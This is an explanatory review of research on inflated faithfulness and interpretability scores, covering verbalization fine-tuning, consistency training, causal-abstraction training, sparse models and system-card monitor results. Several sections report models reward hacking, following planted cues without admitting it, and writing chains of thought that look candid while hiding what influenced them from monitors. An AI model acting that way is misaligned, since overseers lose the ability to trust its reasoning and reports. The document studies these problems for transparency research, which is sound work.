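On the other moral questions and the legal questions, the simulator improved as much as it would have without the reasoning. The model's answers had become more consistent and so easier to guess. That consistency may be useful, but it raised a score meant to measure explanations without making the explanations more informative. Without the control, those two results would have looked like the others.

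### Verbalization fine-tuning

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, intended to make admissions last through later training. The researchers collected cases where a cue had swayed a small Llama model but the model hadn't admitted it. They had a stronger model edit the reasoning in those cases to acknowledge the cue's influence, then trained the Llama model to imitate the edited versions.

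The researchers used two cues for this training. One was a black square that marked the correct option in the examples and a wrong option in the final question. The other was a wrong answer that the researchers forced the model to give first. The share of swayed answers in which the model admitted the cue's influence rose from 1% to 54% with these two cues and from 8% to 43% with five others. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on the other five cues divided by the gain on the training cues, is 35 / 53, or about 0.66.

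Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which paid the model for choosing the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. For comparison, the researchers put two other versions of the model through the same process. One had no preparation. The other had first gone through consistency training, which teaches a model to reason as if the cue were absent. The main measure was undetected influence:

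undetected influence = (1 − admission rate) × rate at which cues sway the answer

These are the averages for the five cues left out of the first stage:

| Preparation | Admission rate before reinforcement learning (%) | Admission rate after (%) | Undetected influence after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| Consistency training | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 |

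All three versions ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time, so they differed only in how often they admitted it. The faulty reward gave no credit for admissions, yet the admission rate rose from 43% to 94%. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already tends to mention cues discovers the rewarded behaviour by writing about it, then continues both to follow the cues and to mention them.

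Before the reinforcement learning, consistency training had done better than verbalization fine-tuning. It had cut undetected influence from 9% to 2.5%, while verbalization fine-tuning had cut it only to 6%. When a model ignores cues, there is little influence to disclose, but this protection disappeared once the reward favoured following them.

The reinforcement learning used all seven cues, so the model had already encountered the cues behind the 6% figure. In a stricter check, the researchers also left three cues out of that stage. Undetected influence was then 15%, compared with 63% for the unprepared model and 66% after consistency training. However, Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the withheld cues were fairly similar to the trained ones.

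#### Admitting too much

A model could also reach a 94% admission rate by blaming cues whether or not they mattered. To check for this, the researchers averaged recall with the share of unswayed answers that contained no false admission. Chance is 50% on this measure. The model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and peaked at 77% during it, but fell to 57% by the end because it was mentioning cues almost every time.

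By then, cues swayed nearly every answer, so a model that always admitted influence would nearly always be correct. We therefore can't use the final admission rate to distinguish accurate reporting from a habit of admitting influence. The earlier 77% is better evidence that the model had learned something about when cues mattered.

The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, many named both the answer the cue favoured and the answer the analysis supported. Afterwards, most mentioned only a hint that a certain answer was correct. The language-model judge gave these vaguer statements full credit. The model sometimes used similar phrases on prompts without any cue, which could trigger false alarms.

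Hase and Potts compared two methods using gpt-oss-120b on MMLU. Counterfactual simulation training raised the G-mean by 27 points, and the older verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. One likely reason is that counterfactual simulation training checks whether the reasoning supports a correct prediction, while verbalization fine-tuning relies on a judge that looks for an admission. But Hase and Potts designed counterfactual simulation training themselves, and their comparison did not include the later reinforcement learning that verbalization fine-tuning is meant to withstand.

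Both methods reward admissions. As Turpin and colleagues warn, penalising what a model writes can lead it to write less of what matters.

### Training on ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* studies transfer in the opposite direction, by training models on varied natural cases and testing them on planted cues. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about what a short piece of code would return. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts.

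They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions. A model sees its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicts whether the edit would change its behaviour. After training two Qwen models on these questions, the researchers asked them whether removing a planted cue would change their answers. The G-means in this table follow from the paper's recall and false positive rates:

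| Model | Cue | Recall, before → after (%) | False positives, before → after (%) | G-mean, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | User's opinion on a moral question | 100 → 82 | 100 → 9 | 0 → 86 |
| Small | Cues on MMLU | 99 → 83 | 99 → 53 | 10 → 62 |
| Large | User's opinion on a moral question | 0 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 33 |
| Large | Cues on MMLU | 19 → 45 | 1 → 1 | 43 → 67 |

The small model originally said yes to almost everything, and the large one almost always said no. Both improved on tests that their training did not imitate, although the large model still missed most of the cases. It ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so its main fault was that it said yes too rarely.

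This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found, but the task is easier in one respect because the question specifies the edit, so the model doesn't have to guess which influence to discuss. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the large model's accuracy at attributing answers to planted cues rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model did not improve.

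The researchers also trained a different model on the same data about each target, and it predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. The gains therefore needn't come from special access to the model's own workings. The training may only teach how the target tends to behave, which another model can also learn. Such predictions can still be accurate and useful, but they are better described as forecasts than as admissions.

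### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise such tests directly. Ordinary training judges each response separately, but some faults appear only when someone compares responses. A model that agrees with every user may seem reasonable in any single conversation. They propose adding a consistency score to the usual training objective:

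objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency score

The score is 0 if a set of responses is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. A chain of thought is consistent if it accounts for the difference between the model's answers to two related prompts. Counterfactual simulation training fits this description.

An advantage of this training is that nobody has to know the true explanation in advance. Checking whether two responses agree is easier than writing a correct account of a model's reasoning, and other language models can do much of the checking. Pres and colleagues also hope the training will generalize beyond the relations it covers, just as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow instructions in general. If the checks cover enough situations, a misleading account should become difficult to maintain.

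The experiments only partly support this hope. Models' admissions carried over to new cues and new subjects, but training on planted cues did not carry over to general questions. Training on varied conversations generalized more widely, which fits the argument that coverage matters. The results for dissuading cues are harder to reconcile with that argument, because consistency on the training questions did not carry over even to new questions with the same cues.

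Pres and colleagues accept that a model can score well on consistency in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time. They also concede that consistent behaviour or explanations do not by themselves guarantee transparency or honesty.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a useless solution of this kind. The researchers tested four forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same with and without a cue. After training, one of their Gemma models answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that points to A, B or C. When the researchers adjusted for this, they found that training had removed only 18% of the model's tendency to follow wrong cues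 placed just after the answer options.

All four methods reduced the influence of wrong cues, but they reduced the influence of correct cues about as much. Ignoring every cue is enough to satisfy the training objective, so the models did not have to learn which cues to follow. The results also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question, and when test cues did too, the methods removed 80% to 100% of the tendency to follow wrong cues. When the cue came after the options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%. A test that used only wrong cues in the trained position would have missed both problems.

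The researchers also examined a few attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another) already known to transmit the influence of cues. Resetting these heads to their values on a prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cues' effect, but the model still used these heads to transmit it.

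## Training that shapes a model's internals to suit a test

Resetting an attention head shows what that part of a network does. Researchers use similar interventions to check whether a network works like a simple algorithm. They can also train the network on those interventions until it passes the check.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method of this kind. One of their tasks uses a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer: 0 to 3 means the answer is the digit at the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. They wanted the network to follow an algorithm that reads each digit separately and then looks up the answer, so they matched each digit with one quarter of an early layer. The test swaps activations between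 two grids:

1. The network processes one grid, the source, and the tester saves the activations in one quarter of the layer, such as the top right.
2. The network processes a second grid, the base, while the tester overwrites its top-right quarter with the saved activations.
3. The algorithm gives its own answer, with the top-right digit from the source and the others from the base.
4. The tester compares the two answers.

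If the base grid's pointer is 2 and the source has an 8 at the top right, the network should answer 8. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm agree. The training objective uses the same swap:

loss = sum over pairs of grids of the mismatch between the network's answer and the algorithm's answer after the swap

If the loss is zero for every pair, swapping the matched activations always has the effect the algorithm predicts. This is provably true of the network, whether or not training on swaps produced it. But it only describes how the network behaves under swaps, which can put it into states that never occur in ordinary use.

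In Geiger and colleagues' smallest example, a tiny network had to output "true" only if both its inputs were true. It was right on all four possible inputs but agreed with the algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. One training update changed the weights slightly and raised agreement to 100% without changing any ordinary answer. The swap used in that update created a state that no real input could produce. The update didn't make the network's ordinary answers easier to predict, because the algorithm already predicted all of them.

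The score also doesn't show what the unswapped parts do. In the digit task, the four quarters make up the whole layer, so information can't bypass them. But when Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to compare sentences, they swapped activations at only one word's position, so information could reach the answer by another route. If that route always influenced the answer, some swaps would produce the wrong output, but this wouldn't happen if the route acted only when the activations were consistent. A perfect score therefore wouldn't rule out such a route, though nobody has shown that networks learn one.

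#### Training swaps and new grids

The digit experiment included an audit with test grids that placed some digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. For example, the top right of the training grids never contained a 1, 2 or 3.

| Training | Correct answers, training grids (%) | Correct answers, new grids (%) | Swap accuracy, training grids (%) | Swap accuracy, new grids (%) |
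|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Extra grids made by swapping pictures | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Activation swaps within the same position | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Activation swaps across positions | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

Swaps within the same position produced the highest score on the training grids, but on new grids they produced a lower score than ordinary training did. The transfer ratio is −3.72 / 10.67, or about −0.35.

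Swaps across positions worked far better, probably because they trained the network on the missing combinations. For example, the activations for a 2 at the bottom left could replace those at the top right. Swapping the pictures themselves worked nearly as well, without any intervention on the network's internals. But in the BERT experiment, similar extra data produced perfect answers and very low swap accuracy, which shows that correct behaviour doesn't guarantee the intended structure. Training on swaps brought both accuracies close to 100%.

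### Fitting the mapping to the network

Geiger and colleagues first chose which activations would match each variable, then trained the network. Researchers who study an existing network often leave it unchanged and instead train a mapping to find where it stores each variable. The mapping is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. The tester swaps some of those numbers and converts the result back into activations.

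In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, if the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be complex enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and can produce every possible answer. A complex mapping can then act, in effect, as a lookup table from inputs to activations that give the answer the algorithm requires.

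The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical example of the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply "Juana". Flexible mappings reached 100% swap accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

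This is a clear case of inflation, because the score rose while the network stayed the same. Swap accuracy was low on test sentences with names that the mapping had not been trained on, which revealed the inflation. An untrained network is another useful control.

The theorem no longer applies when the mapping is restricted to linear functions, and the scores of linear mappings followed the largest model's progress fairly closely. But the result then depends on the network storing information linearly, which it may not do. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable but say they can't justify this formally.

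The theorem is less of a concern for interchange intervention training, where researchers fix the mapping in advance. They still choose which mapping to use, however, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different mappings can give different results. Trying many and reporting the best would be a mild form of the same problem.

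### Softmax linear units

A change in a network's design can also raise an interpretability score. Many neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at the AI company Anthropic with a new activation function:

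SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each activation by its share turns activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 into roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four activations of 1 shrink to a quarter each. This weakens a feature spread over many neurons more than one concentrated in a single neuron.

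To score the result, the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They checked 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer comparison is about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

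The new function alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after the function, but this step can amplify the faint, spread-out features that the function had suppressed. They suspect that the step let the network keep such features where someone who looks only at strong activations would miss them. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation step than before it. The researcher was not blinded, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

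In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the score. A neuron's strongest activations were a poor guide to its weaker ones, at least when researchers try to make the strongest ones easy to interpret. In the terms used for school exams, strong activations are tested elements and weak ones are implicit elements, so this looks like reallocation. Some of the gain was probably real, though. The researchers could now understand many neurons in the first layer, where they had made almost no progress before, and they still considered the change an improvement overall.

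### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are designed to be interpretable. In a bird classifier, for example, one part predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether the bird has brown wings, and a second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the concept predictions are accurate, they seem to explain the species prediction.

However, a predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry other information. Suppose two species both have brown wings. The model could learn to output 0.91 for one and 0.94 for the other. Both predictions are right about the wings, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that people can then no longer read the number as the probability that the concept is present. Rounding the number to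 0 or 1 reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts: train the second part on the true concepts, train it on the first part's predictions, or train both parts together. Joint training seems especially likely to cause leakage, because the first part can then improve the final answer by putting extra information into its concept predictions.

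Leakage scores can also mislead, because a model can score well by not using its concepts to predict the label. One such score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, so lower is better. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a version called ProbCBM and 0.002 for another called ECBM, from one training run each. ECBM's concepts leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image instead of from them, which also means they explain its answers the least of the three.

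Some leakage may be worth tolerating. People may not have named every concept that matters, and some models deliberately let the second part use other information from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this access can make such models much less accurate. It also acknowledges that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee a real bottleneck.

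### Narrow training data

Training data can make a model unusually easy to interpret even if nobody is trying to raise a score. Researchers often test interpretability methods on models with planted behaviours, which they create by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a narrow set of texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models. Some had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, and others to give risky financial advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

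The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they added them to a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, its joke about a barista and a physicist turned into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

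An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. With five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

These traces are a real part of how the models work, since removing the difference from a model's activations made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning texts. In two of the three models tested, removing it also improved predictions of unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. The 91% is therefore accurate for these models but probably overstates how well the method would work on others. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

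Results from mixing in other data support this explanation. When the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agents no longer averaged above 2 on the five-point grading scale. The lower scores partly reflected weaker learning in a small Llama model, which absorbed the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of the planted behaviour, so their traces mostly faded while the behaviour remained.

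### Weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse transformers, language models in which nearly all weights are zero, are the best evidence that training for structure can produce real gains. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

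They then looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To test a circuit, they froze each part outside it at that part's average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit from the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

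Part of this difference may follow from the sparsity itself, since a circuit of any given size has fewer connections when most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models, and the resulting circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the dense model's. But they had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, and nodes are the individual activations a reader has to interpret. Fine-tuning without pruning changed several other interpretability measures about as much as pruning did, so a fair comparison needs a dense model with the same fine-tuning.

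Gao and colleagues' models were sparse during training, which may explain why they did better. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and measured circuit size by counting nodes. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but their advantage on the third was less consistent.

#### Problems with the circuits

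Drori also found that searching for a small circuit can produce a misleading one. In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while choosing the right pronoun took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit than in the full model.

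In another test, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about two people of opposite genders. The full model also got 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender right, but many of the circuits failed on them completely, so someone relying on those circuits would predict the wrong behaviour. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set the rest of the network to zero instead of to its average, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

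Gao and colleagues also used one of their circuits to predict new mistakes by the full model, which is much stronger evidence than the circuit-size score. The circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused the expected mistakes in the full model. This resembles a simulatability test. However, they studied only three tasks in this depth, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

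#### Individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They switched off one nonzero weight at a time, and a language model wrote short rules for when that weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

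| Model | Weights whose rule passed on the original text (%) | Weights whose rule passed reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. The sparse model did less than twice as well as the other on the original text, but more than six times as well on new text. An inflated score would normally shrink under a stricter test, but the sparse model's advantage grew. Sparse training was also not aimed at this test.

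Part of the difference may arise because sparse models have more weights with large effects, which are easier to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. As a possible alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a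 single quotation mark.

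## What comparisons of released models show

Unlike researchers running a controlled experiment, people who compare released models usually don't know exactly how the models' training differed. Developers disclose little about their training data, and two models may differ in size, data, architecture and tuning at once, so any of these differences could explain a higher score. Some comparisons still identify factors other than faithfulness that affect the scores.

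### Longer explanations and word-insertion tests

Siegel and colleagues compared 31 pretrained language models with their instruction-tuned versions. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests. The 62 models came from eight families and had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. The models in each pair share a family and size, so the study is closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons of released models.

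The researchers ran the word-insertion test 20,000 times on each of three datasets, adding a random adjective or adverb each time. The results give two rates:

true positive rate = share of the words that changed the answer that the explanation mentions

false positive rate = share of the words that did not change the answer that the explanation mentions anyway

The original version of this test, from 2023, reports only the true positive rate. A model can therefore raise its score by writing longer explanations that mention more of the input, even if it is no better at picking out the words that mattered. Siegel and colleagues' correlation score uses both rates. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

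| Explanations | Mentions among the 100 words that mattered | Mentions among the 900 that did not | Original score (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0.18 |
| Long | 60 | 360 | 60 | 0.12 |

The longer explanations double the original score but lower the correlation. The two scores were almost unrelated in the real data too, where the original score explained only 6% of the variation in a correlation that also counts how far the model's probabilities shifted.

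Length also affected the comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The pretrained models saw ten examples with explanations written by people and copied the length of those explanations. This made their explanations shorter than those of the instruction-tuned models on the SNLI sentence pairs, but longer on a set of common-sense questions. Whichever group wrote more had higher rates of both kinds. By the correlation score, instruction tuning seemed to make explanations less faithful on SNLI and more faithful on the common-sense questions. The group with the shorter explanations scored better on both datasets, so the correlation score may also depend on length.

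To separate length from quality, Siegel and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and plotted how often they mentioned important words against how often they mentioned unimportant ones. A model that explains itself better should mention more of the important words without mentioning more of the unimportant ones, and larger models did. But instruction-tuned and pretrained models of the same size often fell near the same curve, so instruction tuning had mostly changed how much they mentioned.

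Instruction tuning can inflate the original score even if no developer has tried to raise it, because it makes models write more in general. This is some evidence of inflation in released models, though the inflation doesn't come from training on the test.

The advantage of larger models is more encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues are cautious about it. Explanations that imitated human ones scored about as well as those the instruction-tuned models wrote in their own way. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model may use it, and a plausible explanation will then be accurate whether or not the model can report on its own workings. Such accuracy would be little help in the cases that worry people most, where a model has reasons they would disapprove of. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on questions that have several plausible routes to an answer.

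### Instruction tuning on medical questions

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, found a larger benefit from instruction tuning. They changed whole concepts in a question, such as a clinical detail, instead of inserting single words. Their score is the correlation between a concept's effect on the answer and the importance the explanation gives it. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. These are the results on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, with 90% confidence intervals:

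| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.084 (−0.206 to 0.377) | 0.217 (−0.066 to 0.510) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.019 (−0.269 to 0.312) | 0.286 (−0.010 to 0.585) |

The study used only 20 questions, and all four intervals include zero. The increase for either model could easily be due to chance.

Even if the gain from instruction tuning is real, part of it may come from how it was measured. A language model had to judge which concepts each explanation treated as important, and the models without instruction tuning tended to write long, confusing explanations, so the tuned models may simply be easier to grade. McMillan and colleagues accept that the higher scores may partly reflect better instruction-following.

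Prompts had effects of a similar size. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.143 on MedQA when its prompt included three worked examples and 0.418 when it answered first and explained afterwards. This 0.275 difference, with the same model weights, is slightly larger than the apparent gain of 0.267 from instruction tuning. A developer who changed the prompt between two releases could therefore report a higher score without improving the model.

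McMillan and colleagues also found that the more accurate models had lower faithfulness scores. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of the MedQA questions correctly and scored 0.169 for faithfulness, while the smallest model answered 44% correctly and scored 0.286. Siegel and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models scoring higher. McMillan and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence because it comes from only three models and 20 questions, but the two tests also measure different things. A model could be good at mentioning an inserted adverb and bad at explaining how a symptom affected its diagnosis.

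### Predicting 18 models from their explanations

Mayne and colleagues have the broadest evidence that released models' explanations are informative. They measured simulatability gains for 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The gains ranged from 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

Training aimed at this score is unlikely to have inflated it, because Mayne and colleagues introduced it after the models they tested were released. Still, developers could have trained on the datasets, which are public and mostly old, or for earlier versions of the simulatability idea. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their score as a training incentive. If developers do so, later models' scores would need to be interpreted more cautiously.

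#### Borrowed explanations

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family:

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation (%) | Gain with another model's explanation (%) | Share of the gain that remained (%) |
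|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

A model's own explanation was consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders cannot see. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought first, so private reasoning text cannot fully account for it.

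But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Another model's explanation can still be accurate, since models that give the same answer may often weigh the evidence in similar ways. But a new model could score well mainly by writing what any competent model would write. The difference between the scores for a model's own explanations and for another model's is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the score alone. That difference may shrink if the other model has trained on the first model's behaviour, as the outside predictors in *Would this change your answer?* had.

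#### Differences between models

Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Scores depended more on the subject of the questions than on which of the leading models was tested. Averaged over models, explanations produced 42.8% of the possible improvement on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. A ranking of models could therefore change with the mix of questions.

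Scores also depend on how consistently a model answers. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so even an observer who knew a model's most likely answer to every question would make some wrong predictions. Mayne and colleagues estimated that such an observer would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement for a Qwen model and 91.0% for a Gemma model. The two models' actual scores were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's was 46% of its limit and Gemma's was 38%. Making a model's answers more consistent could raise its limit without changing how well it explains them.

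An average can also hide explanations that are badly wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

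The worst explanations did not usually involve sensitive characteristics. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were no more likely when a person's sex, race or age changed. In a breast cancer dataset, the detail most strongly linked to misleading explanations was radiation therapy. They were 1.83 times as common when it changed as when it stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing technical reasoning and are not hiding social bias. None of these tasks gave the models a clear reason to conceal anything, so the results don't show how faithful their explanations would be if they had one.

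### Rates of cue admission

Cue tests are harder to compare between models. Chen and colleagues (2025) found admission rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 14 points. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, changing only the judging method made almost as large a difference. A gap of this size between two papers therefore means little unless they used the same judge. Comparisons within one experiment are fairer, but a judge may still recognise one model's way of admitting cue use more easily than another's.

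The rate also covers only the answers that a cue changed, and those differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with cues. One follows the cue 300 times and admits it 75 times, while the other follows it 20 times and admits it five times. Both have an admission rate of 25%, but the first model has 225 unadmitted cases and the second has only 15. The second model's rate is also based on only 20 cases, so its true rate could be from about 10% to 50%.

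Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. As models get better at resisting planted cues, fewer answers remain for the test to score. Those answers may be unusual, for example because they come from questions where the model was already unsure. The admission rate can therefore rise or fall between releases without any change in the model's tendency to disclose what influenced it.

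### What developers disclose

To interpret a faithfulness score in a system card, the safety report that developers publish with many of their models, readers need to know whether training included prompts like those in the test and whether graders saw the model's reasoning. Suppose a new model's reasoning mentions 70% of the cues that affect its answers, up from 25% for its predecessor. If the developer trained the new model on similar cues, the improvement may not extend to other influences, just as the gains from Hase and Potts's training on cues did not extend to general questions. If graders saw the reasoning and rewarded it for seeming candid, the model may have learned to produce reasoning that looks candid. When a developer discloses neither fact, outsiders cannot treat the higher score as a gain in transparency.

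In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. This makes one route to inflated scores less likely. But Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in the card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

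#### Scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much more detailed tests. A second model, the monitor, judges what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or both. The score is the square of the G-mean, which is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless ones it clears.

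When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra generally scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference came from length. Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves them nearly empty, which gives the monitor less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, most of the gap closed among the longer ones. As in Siegel and colleagues' study, length affects the score, so a developer could probably raise the average by making a model write more.

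On some tests, the gap remained. One of them checked whether a patient's opinion influenced a model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Scoring the chain of thought and scoring the final answers would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether Astra had become more open.

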